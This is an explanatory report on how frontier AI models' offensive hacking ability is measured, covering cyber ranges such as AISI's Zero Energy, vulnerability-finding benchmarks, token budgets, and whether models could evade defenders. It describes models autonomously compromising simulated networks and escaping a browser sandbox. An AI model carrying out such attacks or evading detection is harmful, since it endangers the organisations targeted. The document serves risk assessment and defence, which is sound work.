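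Astra's discoveries included a zero-day in a widely used database system, which let it run commands with the database server's rights. It also found a way for an app on an up-to-date phone to change or delete text messages when it was only allowed to read them. Astra exploited a common browser's JavaScript engine too, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which is meant to contain attacks from web pages. The exploit alone wouldn't take over a normally configured browser.

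Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In OpenAI's expert-led assessment, however, Astra escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The two assessments used different targets and procedures, so Astra's score of zero on Irregular's Elite challenges doesn't establish that it can't break into a hardened target.

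### A real flaw that nine models missed

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American consulting firm Booz Allen, gives much less impressive results for how well models find real flaws. Its Cyber Weapon Index ranks 18 American and Chinese models by the average of two scores, one for how far a model gets in an attack on a live network and one for vulnerability research in compiled software without the source code. The models had no special supporting software and issued commands one at a time.

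The vulnerability test used two programs. The first was small and contained a planted flaw, and Booz Allen writes that models of every kind scored "near ceiling" on it. The second was a large software library in real use, with a subtle flaw that nobody had seen before. Booz Allen reports that nine frontier models all scored zero on it, including one that analysed the right component but dismissed it as safe.

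Booz Allen's account has inconsistencies. The same paragraph says that Anthropic's frontier models identified the real flaw and that Claude Mythos could exploit it. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* suggests that the zeros describe the scoring and not every attempt. It seems more likely that the nine models didn't include Mythos. Mythos scored 74 for vulnerability research, and the next model scored only 43. That lead is hard to explain if every model did about equally well on the planted flaw and Mythos scored nothing on the real one. Eight models also have a vulnerability score of zero, which is hard to reconcile with near-perfect results on the planted flaw.

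Much of the difference between Booz Allen's two results is due to the task. The models and the way of running them stayed the same, but performance fell sharply when the flaw was real and the program was large. However, several things changed at once, including program size and how subtle the flaw was, and the comparison covers only one flaw of each kind.

Irregular's results are also compatible with one missed flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 15% of FrontierCyber's challenges, so it would probably fail any particular one. If nine models each had an independent 15% chance of finding a flaw, all nine would miss it about 23% of the time. In practice, all nine would miss it more often, because a flaw that is hard for one model is usually hard for the others.

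Results also depend on which models are tested. Mythos could exploit the flaw under conditions in which the others failed, and FrontierCyber shows a large gain from Sol to Astra, which Booz Allen hadn't tested. Booz Allen's (2026) update on 28 October expanded the index to 30 models and ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first, with a new high for identifying flaws in real-world software. A conclusion about what models can't find may therefore hold for only a couple of months.

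Refusals are a weaker explanation for the nine zeros. Booz Allen reports that OpenAI's general model refused an attack task that required stealth, while a version tuned for security work carried it out. Such refusals could lower a model's score for attacking the network, but they are less likely to affect its search for flaws, because Booz Allen found in October that models that refused to attack would still do vulnerability research.

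Claude Sonnet 5 ranked 15th of the 18 models, scoring 13 on the index against 80 for Mythos, but it "rivaled" Mythos when Booz Allen gave it an attack harness with tools, memory and feedback. The Next Web describes this as closing a 67-point gap, but Booz Allen published no score for Sonnet with the harness. Booz Allen presents the harness as a way to link actions into a sustained operation, and doesn't claim that it helped Sonnet find the flaw in the library. The company has a commercial interest in alarming findings because it sells products for disrupting AI attackers. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment.

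Lee and Brumley tested the harness with better controls and found a smaller effect. OpenAI's coding tool helped GPT-5.5 get its own code running on one more V8 flaw and cut the cost per run from $51 to $10. Mythos Preview succeeded on 18 flaws with the plain harness. Coaching helped GPT-5.5 with the middle steps but hurt Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gained some control inside the engine on 16 flaws without coaching and 8 with it.

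These results can fit with Booz Allen's. A network intrusion has many separate steps, and a harness can keep track of the machines and passwords the model has already found. Building a V8 exploit depends more on solving one difficult problem, where such tracking probably helps less.

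## What do simulated attacks on whole networks measure?

A capture-the-flag task usually ends when the solver breaks into one system. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines, where breaking into one machine matters only if it helps the attacker reach the next. The designers choose a starting position, such as an ordinary employee's account, and a goal, such as copying a database. They leave a chain of weaknesses that leads from one to the other. One machine might hold a password for a second, and the second might run an outdated program that gives an intruder administrator rights. The designers can score the model on whether it reached the goal or on how many steps it completed along the way.

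A range modelled on Harrow Freight would probably start with the intruder already on the machine that runs the booking site. AISI starts its ranges after the intruder has gained initial access, so the ranges test only the later stages of an intrusion.

The model also has to work out what needs doing. In OpenAI's Binary Exploitation scenario, the model must notice that an internal server runs a modified program, find a copy, work out how it functions and then break into the server. In a CTF, the designer would give the solver the program and tell them to analyze it. Older models solved the scenario only when OpenAI gave them some of the technical details, but GPT-5.3-Codex solved it without them.

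### OpenAI's Cyber Range

A model passes a scenario on OpenAI's Cyber Range if it succeeds in at least one of sixteen trials. GPT-5.3-Codex passed twelve of the fifteen scenarios (80%) and GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight (53%).

GPT-5.3-Codex passed five scenarios that GPT-5.2-Codex had failed, and failed one that GPT-5.2-Codex had passed. The older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed two of those five. No earlier model in OpenAI's comparison had passed the other three: Binary Exploitation, one about getting around a firewall, and one in which the model has to control a machine over an unreliable connection.

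In its table, OpenAI credits GPT-5.2-Codex with solving the lost scenario, Leaked Token, but in the text below, it credits GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The table is probably right, because the passes it lists match the percentages OpenAI reports for both models. OpenAI also repaired an unintended flaw in this scenario after GPT-5.2-Codex's release, so GPT-5.2-Codex may have faced an easier version.

A model can pass a scenario without being able to solve it reliably. If it succeeds in 5% of trials, it has a 56% chance of passing, because its chance of failing all sixteen trials is 0.95^16 ≈ 0.44.

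| Chance of success in one trial | Chance of a pass in sixteen trials |
|---|---|
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 20% | 97% |
| 50% | over 99.9% |

A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt on every scenario would pass 56% of them on average, close to GPT-5.2-Codex's score. With a 10% chance it would pass 81%, close to GPT-5.3-Codex's. The rise from 53% to 80% could therefore come from a model that still fails about nine attempts in ten. Success rates surely vary between scenarios, though. OpenAI writes that GPT-5.3-Codex can "reliably" handle the unreliable connection, for instance, and the model may solve the easiest scenarios every time. OpenAI's table lists only passes and fails, so it doesn't show whether success rates are low throughout or high on some scenarios.

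Whether a low success rate is worrying depends on the attacker. At a 5% success rate, a criminal who tries the same attack on a thousand poorly protected companies would break into about fifty, and might not care which ones. A 5% chance is much less useful to Harrow's rival, who wants one particular bid.

OpenAI also acknowledges that its simulated networks contain fewer distractions than networks people have used for years. At Harrow, an intruder might find nine old copies of the bid and a list of passwords that stopped working in 2019. On a simulated network, a password the model finds is more likely to be useful.

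### Why another test gave GPT-5.3-Codex zero

GPT-5.3-Codex solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks, although OpenAI published that result alongside the 80% on its own range.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains how the company builds its test from real incidents. Its researchers record the attacker's decisions and the conditions at the time, then turn these into an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and what the attacker needs before each step. They then build a new network around the tree. It can include old systems, inconsistent security settings and monitoring tools that react to the intruder. Some scenarios have simulated employees who vary in how easily a stranger can fool them, and others require the model to pick out information from a recorded meeting. Irregular keeps these scenarios and its tests of single skills private.

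The difference in scoring rules can't explain the zero, because a single success would have counted under either rule, but it does affect how later models score. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27% and GPT-6 Astra averaged 59%. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, so it would have scored 90% under a rule like OpenAI's.

A difference in difficulty between OpenAI's and Irregular's tests is a better explanation. All four models in OpenAI's comparison passed the same seven of its fifteen scenarios, including one that requires only basic movement between machines and gaining higher privileges. These seven account for 47 percentage points of GPT-5.3-Codex's 80% score. The model still failed OpenAI's hardest scenarios on evading defences and attacking network infrastructure, which are probably closer to Irregular's. Irregular also tests skills that OpenAI's scenario descriptions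 don't mention, such as deceiving employees, and a model that lacks one necessary skill scores zero however good it is at the rest.

The companies may also have used different supporting software and limits on these two tests. Neither has published the number of steps in each scenario, so outsiders can't tell how much harder Irregular's are. The two results suggest that GPT-5.3-Codex could complete fairly short attacks on uncluttered networks, but not that it could complete long ones with many dead ends. Readers also can't tell from a score of zero whether the model failed at the first obstacle or the last.

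### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI counts completed steps, so its results show partial progress. One of its two ranges, The Last Ones, is a simulated corporate network where the model has to steal data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps. AISI groups these steps into nine milestones, from a first look around the network to full control of it. The other range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical machinery.

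Folkerts and colleagues at AISI and Irregular tested seven models on these ranges in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026). None of the models finished either range, and the best single run on The Last Ones reached 22 steps. AISI saw the first complete attack two months after the newest of those models came out, and reported it in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

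| Model on The Last Ones | Token budget | Average steps, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview, version tested in April 2026 | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | about 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version reported in May 2026 | 100 million | Not stated | 6 of 10 |

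The average for GPT-5.5 comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, which describes AISI's chart. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* says AISI's first report gave the model's number of complete attacks as 2 of 10. AISI's May post gives 3 of 10 and doesn't explain the change.

Progress on Cooling Tower came later. The most recent models in the paper by Folkerts and colleagues averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past three. The April version of Mythos Preview didn't finish either. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers that come before the industrial equipment, so its failure isn't evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. GPT-5.5 didn't finish in AISI's first report. The newer version of Mythos Preview then completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

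Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap at least as large as 3 versus 6 completions out of ten would still occur by chance about 37% of the time. The completions of Cooling Tower are stronger evidence that the newer version had improved, because no model had completed it before. AISI had received a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, meaning a version saved later in its development, so a test result can go out of date even while a model's name stays the same.

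### How long would a person take?

Folkerts and colleagues estimate that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete The Last Ones, while AISI's April post gives 20 hours. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls, both repeat the 20-hour figure. The post doesn't explain the increase. AISI presents both figures as estimates, and neither its post nor the paper by Folkerts and colleagues mentions timing an expert on the whole range.

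The difference doesn't affect AISI's estimates of how fast hacking ability is doubling, because AISI leaves its ranges out of that calculation. But it matters to anyone who cites the range as proof that a model can do 20 hours of expert work, because the evidence only supports an estimate of about two or three working days.

The steps also differ in how long they would take an expert. Folkerts and colleagues write that the best run completed 22 steps, covering roughly 6 of the estimated 14 hours. That is 69% of the steps but only 43% of the time. If these were the first 22 steps, they would take an expert an average of about 16 minutes each, and the last ten would take about 48 minutes each. Counting steps therefore overstates how close a model that averages 22 steps is to finishing.

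### What more tokens buy

AISI's results also depend on the token budget. On The Last Ones, steps completed rise roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of tokens:

average steps ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

Here a and b are constants for a given model, and b is the number of extra steps it completes on average with ten times as many tokens. For Opus 4.6, b is about 6, because its average rose from 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens to about 16 at 100 million. Each doubling of the number of tokens adds just under two steps.

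Under this relationship, each additional step takes more tokens than the last. If it continued, Opus 4.6 would need hundreds of times more than 100 million tokens to average all 32 steps. Mythos Preview, a better model, averaged 22 steps at 100 million tokens. Its lead over Opus 4.6 was about as large as the gain Opus 4.6 had made from using ten times as many tokens.

Such runs cost little for a criminal. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs of up to 50 million tokens on separate hacking tasks cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Models solved about 8% of those tasks only when AISI raised the limit from 10 to 50 million tokens. In the same post, AISI discusses cost per success, a measure proposed by Irregular that divides the cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. It usually falls as the token budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens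 go mostly to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. This measure may be more informative to an attacker than the success rate. On The Last Ones, a success rate of 3 in 10 means about 3.3 runs per complete attack, and a rate of 6 in 10 means about 1.7.

Folkerts and colleagues saw no plateau up to 100 million tokens, but later results are more mixed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared each model's score at the full token budget with its score at half that budget. It counted a model as having levelled off if its score was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Three of the five models it examined on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million tokens, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score and Mythos Preview at a high one.

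AISI had written in April that Mythos Preview was still improving at the token limit. The two findings are compatible because McFadyen and colleagues used the newer checkpoint. By 100 million tokens, the newer checkpoint's unfinished runs were probably stuck on something that more time with the same simple harness wouldn't fix, though a different harness might help.

### Thirty-two steps in a row

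Suppose the 32 steps are independent and each has the same chance p of success. The chance of completing them all is p^32. To finish 30% of the time, a model needs p = 0.3^(1/32), or about 96.3%. To finish 60% of the time, it needs about 98.4%. Cutting the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% would double the rate of complete attacks.

AISI's April results allow a rough check of these assumptions. If a model had a 96.3% chance of completing each step and stopped at its first failure, it would complete about 18 steps on average, and its unsuccessful runs would average about 12. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps. Three of its ten runs covered all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. Those seven seem to have got further than the assumptions predict, though they are too few to rule out luck. This would make sense if the later steps are harder, as the human time estimates also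 suggest.

Real steps depend on each other. An agent that fails can often try again, so the 96.3% is its chance of getting past a step eventually. Tokens it uses retrying step five are no longer available for step thirty. A complete list of machines made early on can help with every later step, while a wrong conclusion about the network can waste hours. Separate runs also share weaknesses, so a model that is poor at reverse engineering will tend to stop at the same place each time.

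In the extreme case, a model could complete 31 steps every time and have a 30% chance at the remaining one. It would finish as often as a model that completes each of the 32 steps 96.3% of the time. To improve, the first model would need a single new skill, which might arrive suddenly with the next release, while the second would need to become slightly more reliable at every step. Publishing the step at which each run stopped would help distinguish these cases.

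In Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, the company tries to account for unequal steps when it rates how hard a scenario is for people. It scores each step s from 0 to 10 and combines the n steps as follows:

scenario score = o/5 + ln(e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ) − (n − 1))

The term o is a separate score for planning and coordination. The exponentials make the hardest steps dominate the total. Irregular applied the formula to a ten-step exercise modelled on a Russian espionage group. The hardest step scored 3.4, and a later step in which the attacker collects data scored 0.8. The whole exercise scored 5.4, of which planning contributed about 0.8. The number of steps also affects the total. Thirty-two steps that each score 3.0, which a newcomer to security research could handle one at a time, combine to 6.4 before planning is included, a level that calls for an experienced researcher. The scale is based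 on Irregular's judgement, and the steps that people find hard aren't always the ones that stop a model.

### A range that outsiders can run

OpenAI, Irregular and AISI keep their ranges private, so other researchers can't repeat the tests or check whether a scenario is as hard as its designers believe. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presented an open alternative in June. The researchers, from Fudan University in China, released the simulated networks and the software that runs the agents and verifies their results.

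The benchmark has two parts. In the web part, agents start outside and look for 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. This tests initial access, which AISI's ranges leave out. In the other part, agents start from an entry point into each of eight company-like networks, which have 156 internal machines in total. Some machines have no prepared weakness, so an agent can waste time on them, as it could in a real office.

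GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, did best of the six systems that Liu and colleagues tested, solving 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. The second figure is close to GPT-5.5's 3 complete attacks in 10 attempts on The Last Ones only by coincidence. AISI measures the share of attempts that reached the end of one long chain, while Liu and colleagues measure the share of many separate tasks that the system completed.

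They also tested the systems with hints. For a web application, an agent may get only the address, the address and a list of the pages with flaws, or all of that plus the type of each flaw. For a network, the information ranges from only an entry point to a map and then to specific known vulnerabilities. More concrete hints raised GPT-5.5's scores to 33.0% on the web tasks and 46.3% on the network tasks. Finding the weak points was therefore a large part of the difficulty, but the system still failed most of the tasks with this help. These comparisons also help judge supervised attacks, because a skilled person working with the agent could supply similar hints.

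Using real applications also let the agents find flaws that weren't on the researchers' list, including a zero-day in ComfyUI, a program for generating images. A range built entirely from planted weaknesses would have given them less chance to do this.

Because the tasks are published, developers may train future models on them, intentionally or not, so a high score in 2027 will be harder to interpret than GPT-5.5's low one. For now, the failures are informative. The agents overlooked hidden parts of websites, gave different results from one run to the next and often couldn't connect several steps inside a network. Some of the networks also contained decoy machines and protective software. Agents attacked the decoys and left warning signs that a defender could have noticed.

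## What happens when the target is hardened or defended?

An agent that attacks a decoy machine on a cyber range usually loses only time, because no defender is there to lock it out. Most ranges also have weak security settings and a route to the goal that the designers deliberately included. A designer can remove one of these advantages for the attacker and keep the others, so two tests on "secure" networks may measure quite different things.

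A network without a planted route isn't necessarily secure. Nobody built Harrow Freight's network to be hacked, but it could still be full of old passwords and outdated programs. A hardened network can also have a planted route if its designer sets up strong protections but leaves one gap for the test. A poorly secured network is still defended if its administrator reads every alert and disconnects suspicious machines within minutes.

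The Last Ones had a planted route, weak settings and no defenders. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a newer range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted route. Mathur calls Zero Energy "weakly defended", a phrase AISI used for The Last Ones. The phrase also fits Zero Energy, because no security team was watching.

### How AISI built Zero Energy

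AISI spent five months building the range with SpecterOps, an American security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, helped review the security architecture. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security, the network has three Active Directory forests, one each for its corporate, management and research systems. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. Each forest has its own administrators, so an intruder who takes over one doesn't automatically control the others.

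The company's administrators use a dedicated workstation, which keeps their passwords off ordinary office machines. Systems sign or encrypt their internal traffic to make it harder to forge or read. Endpoint protection software runs automatically on each machine and looks for malicious activity.

The models started on a separate machine that had common hacking tools and could reach the network, but they had no login for any of the company's Windows accounts. They also had no internet access, so they couldn't look up articles or download other tools. AISI separately monitored their actions to keep them within the limits of the test, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

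To succeed, a model had to recover the password hash of the main administrator account in the research network. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and an attacker can use this kind to log in without knowing the password. The test was easy to mark because a model either submitted the correct hash or didn't, as with the flag in a CTF.

AISI describes the network as having "no known attack path". Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, citing another site's summary, reports that the NCSC's design review found no complete route to the goal. Two models then reached the goal in 23 runs, so the reviewers' failure to find a route was weak evidence that none existed. AISI's own review had also missed a mistake in the router's settings that helped the models.

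### The results

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Even if that run counts as a failure, the model succeeded 92% of the time.

Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* put the fastest run in their headlines. That run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long and used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million AISI had allowed on The Last Ones.

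AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." CursDeGuvernare reports that AISI raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year, but models still improved faster than it predicted. GPT-6 Astra came out five months after a model first completed The Last Ones in April, so the best models reached the new standard in about the time AISI needed to build the test.

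AISI reports Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other companies' models in the future. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* concludes that the Astra models are far more capable than Claude Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. But until Mythos Preview is tested on Zero Energy, its results on the easier range can't show whether it is behind Astra or by how much.

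Both Astra models formed hypotheses about how the network's protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. They combined what they had learned on different systems and drew on knowledge of cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems and network protocols. CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI describing this work as "original and experimental security research", which the institute hadn't seen on its earlier ranges.

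Some of that novelty may come from the test. On a range with a planted route, a known technique may work at every step, so a model has little need to do research. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy every time, so a difficult network isn't enough to produce successful research. Between the July and September model releases, the success rate on Zero Energy rose from 0% to 100%. The same change of model raised the average on Irregular's tests of multi-stage attacks only from 27% to 59%, so Zero Energy may depend heavily on one ability that Sol lacked.

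The ability to combine findings could also explain why Astra solved Zero Energy but none of Irregular's Elite challenges. Those challenges generally concern one product each, whereas a company network contains many products that trust one another. An intruder can exploit the connections between them even if each product is fairly secure by itself. However, the Elite challenges may just be harder.

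### How much of the attack did the models carry out?

AISI had intended the models to break in from outside, but the router mistake removed that stage. AISI calls the resulting position "assumed compromise", a security-testing term for an exercise that starts with the intruder already inside. The models still had to carry out an unaided attack from inside the network, as on AISI's earlier ranges.

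It is unclear how much credit the models deserve for using the mistake. Help Net Security describes an opening that they had to exploit, while the AISI statement that Mathur quotes describes access they had from the start. The test doesn't show that the models could have broken in if the router had been set up correctly, although real companies also have badly configured routers that criminals would use if they found them. In the next version, AISI plans to isolate the network better and test models from starting positions both outside and inside it.

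The mistake can't explain the whole result. If Sol attacked the same version of the network, as AISI's comparison implies, it had the same advantage and still never reached the goal. The same argument applies to every other weakness in the range's protections, so these flaws may have made success possible without making it easy.

The narrow goal also limits what the test shows about autonomy, because AISI named the exact account whose hash the models had to recover. An agent told only to steal Harrow's bid would first have to work out which machine held it and which account could open it. Anews reports that researchers saw the findings as support for OpenAI's Critical rating of both models. One route to that rating requires a model to work from "only a high level desired goal", and recovering a particular administrator's password hash is a fairly specific goal. However, the models had to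 work out how to get from the starting machine to that account without any hints from AISI.

Switching off the safeguards makes the result less informative about ordinary customers, but it doesn't weaken the claim that the models worked alone. Some test conditions probably made the models look weaker than they are. AISI notes that better supporting software or a larger budget could improve the results. The Astra models already succeed every time on this range, so improvements could only make them faster or cheaper here, but might turn failures into successes on a harder network.

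### How closely did the range resemble a real company?

Zero Energy's security patches dated from before September 2026. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to Diario TI, so the network was at least ten weeks out of date. Software makers might have fixed some of the flaws by then, so the result doesn't show that the model could compromise a fully patched network. But many companies are more than ten weeks behind, and the old patches make the test more realistic for them.

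The missing Windows protections are a more serious gap. AISI turned off virtualization-based security because it didn't work well inside the simulation, where the Windows machines were virtual. One of its features, Credential Guard, isolates login secrets so that an intruder who controls a machine can't easily copy them. The models' goal was to obtain a login secret, but Credential Guard doesn't protect every place where Windows stores them, so it might have blocked the models, slowed them down or made no difference. AISI could find out by repeating the test with the protection on.

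The network was also small, with no cloud services. AISI acknowledges that most organizations rely on cloud services to manage logins and that a network entirely on the company's own premises "is unusual today". It isn't obvious whether a cloud service would help or hinder an attacker. A large provider may fix flaws faster than Harrow could, but anyone with an internet connection can reach its login page.

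Zero Energy had no real users and none of the clutter that builds up over the years. At Harrow, an intruder could waste hours on a forgotten server, or save a lot of work if it runs a ten-year-old program with a well-known flaw. Employees sometimes give away passwords and sometimes report odd behaviour on their computers. Leaving these things out makes the range less like a real company, but not clearly easier to attack.

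### What the NCSC concluded

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, gave the agency's response the same day in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine quotes his warning that the results aren't "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today". He also wrote that they provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

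Haigh still considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly encounters. Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's account of his post.

His two conclusions are compatible because they concern different companies. A test with no defenders can't show that a model would beat a good security team. But many companies have no such team, or have one that works only during office hours. For them, the lack of defenders in the test matters little, and the main doubt is whether the model could get into the network in the first place. Haigh doesn't put a number on his estimate, so it could refer to a small minority of networks.

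The NCSC told organizations to treat any assessment of their hacking risks made in 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It also advised them to remove unnecessary internet access and to take hours instead of days to patch the systems that remain exposed. It told owners of old systems that they can't patch or monitor to replace them or take them offline, and to assume until then that an intruder may already be inside. Haigh acknowledged that only the urgency of this advice was new. He expected open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027.

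### Can the models avoid detection?

Success on Zero Energy reveals very little about whether a model can avoid detection. The models could have set off hundreds of alerts and still solved every run, because no person or AI system was responding to the alerts. The endpoint protection may have blocked some actions automatically, but it didn't stop either Astra model from reaching the goal. AISI also gave the models only an objective, so they had no particular reason to avoid detection, and a run that set off many alerts would not prove that they can't.

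AISI had acknowledged the same problem after testing Mythos Preview in April. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes the institute as writing that its ranges had no active defenders and "no penalties" for actions that would trigger alerts. AISI therefore couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. It planned to simulate networks both hardened and defended, with endpoint detection and people or software responding in real time, but Zero Energy covers only part of that plan.

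Tests that measure evasion separately give some reason to think that models are worse at it than at other hacking skills. On the short tasks set by Irregular, GPT-5.3-Codex barely improved on its predecessor at evasion, though it did much better at network attacks. It also failed OpenAI's hardest evasion scenario. The only two of Irregular's short tasks that Astra never solved were also evasion tasks. Two tasks are too few to establish a general weakness, and a model that can't get past one security product may get past another.

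Irregular's CyScenarioBench comes closer to a defended network because it includes reactive monitoring tools. Astra's average there is well below its perfect record on Zero Energy. The monitoring may explain part of the difference, but the scenarios also require other skills, and Irregular's average doesn't show how much each factor contributes.

Diario TI reports Haigh's view that attacks by the newest models would be detectable, but that this helps only if defenders react in time. A simple model shows how much depends on speed. Suppose a security team is equally likely to stop the intruder in any hour, and takes m hours on average. The chance that an attack lasting t hours finishes first is:

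P(attack finishes) = e^(−t/m)

The table applies this formula to AISI's times. The response times are hypothetical.

| Average time to stop the intruder | GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest run (5.3 hours) | GPT-6.2 Astra, median (15.4 hours) | GPT-6 Astra, median (42.6 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 27% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| 24 hours | 80% | 53% | 17% |
| One week | 97% | 91% | 78% |

Both models solve the undefended range every time, but against a team that takes a day on average to respond, the newer model would complete a median-length attack undisturbed about three times as often as the older one. Both would usually succeed if the team took a week. A median GPT-6.2 Astra run started at 6:00 on a Friday evening would end before 9:30 on Saturday morning, when Harrow's office is probably empty.

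Real attacks would differ from this model in some ways that help the attacker and others that help the defender. Some of the time in AISI's runs went on research that an attacker could do beforehand, unseen, on a private copy of the same software. Tools built for one victim might also work on the next, so later attacks could be shorter. However, an AI model that has to avoid detection must work more slowly, and a single careless action can alert a security team that would otherwise have noticed nothing for days.

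A test with human defenders would be expensive. Twelve runs of about 15 hours each would take roughly 185 hours of watching, and twelve runs at GPT-6 Astra's median would take more than 500. The defenders would also know that an attack was coming, whereas a real security team spends most of its time on false alarms. They would learn from each run, so the model's twelfth attempt would face a better team than its first. AI defenders are cheaper, and testers can reset them between runs. But beating a weak AI defender doesn't show that a model could beat a good security team, so testers would need to measure the defender's skill as well as the attacker's.

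## Why can a test neither prove nor rule out full automation?

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all twelve of its runs, which shows that it can take over that network under AISI's conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but this result is much less conclusive, because someone with better supporting software or a larger budget might have got Sol to succeed. One success is enough to show that a model can do something, but showing that it can't would require testing every way of using it, including ways nobody has thought of yet.

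OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that Sol and a smaller model, Terra, "were unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets" in testing. Elsewhere, OpenAI wrote that Sol had not produced a complete working exploit for the Chromium or Firefox browsers "under the conditions tested", and added that benchmarks can't capture every way of using a model or combining it with other tools. This second, more careful statement is closer to what a failed test can support.

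People mostly want to know whether a model could automate attacks on real companies, whose staff respond to alarms. Success on a simulated network is only part of the evidence for that, because somebody still has to judge whether the differences between the simulation and a real company matter.

### Passing every test without proof

The GPT-5.3-Codex system card says that excelling on OpenAI's three hacking tests is "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. A poor result on any of them is therefore a reason to conclude that a model isn't High. OpenAI had concluded this about earlier models, including GPT-5.2-Codex, which did not operate consistently enough. But a model can do well on all three without being High, because the tests leave out active defenders and the clutter of a real network.

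OpenAI designed the three tests to screen out models that clearly fall short of High capability, so no score on them could prove that a model was High. When GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, OpenAI could no longer rule out that the model was High, and it chose to apply the safeguards without proof.

The weak point is the word "necessary". OpenAI based it on a review of past incidents, and attackers who use AI may not need the same mix of skills as the people behind those incidents. A poor result also counts against a model only if the test brought out its best work. Suppose a tester starts with a probability q that a model has some ability, and the test misses the ability with probability m. If a model without the ability always fails, then after a failure:

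P(has the ability | failed) = mq / (mq + 1 − q)

If q is 50% and a model fails a test that misses the ability 5% of the time, the probability that the model has the ability falls to about 5%. If the test misses the ability 40% of the time, the probability falls only to 29%. In 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a system lacks offensive hacking abilities. Anyone making that argument needs some idea of m, the test's miss rate, and testers rarely have a good estimate of it.

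### What chance allows

Even a perfect test leaves uncertainty if the tester runs it only a few times. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails all n attempts with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest success rate that would still produce n failures at least 5% of the time is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For a model that succeeds every time, the matching lower limit is 0.05^(1/n). Both are one-sided limits at 95% confidence.

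| Result | True success rate that fits it |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | Up to 26% |
| 0 of 16 | Up to 17% |
| 0 of 59 | Up to 5% |
| 0 of 299 | Up to 1% |
| 12 of 12 | At least 78% |

GPT-5.3-Codex failed all sixteen trials on each of three scenarios in OpenAI's Cyber Range. At 95% confidence, its success rate on any one of them could still be as high as 17%, or about one attempt in six. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 failures in a row. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $429, and at that price 299 runs would cost about $128,000. A large developer can afford that, but the runs would cover only one network and one way of running the model.

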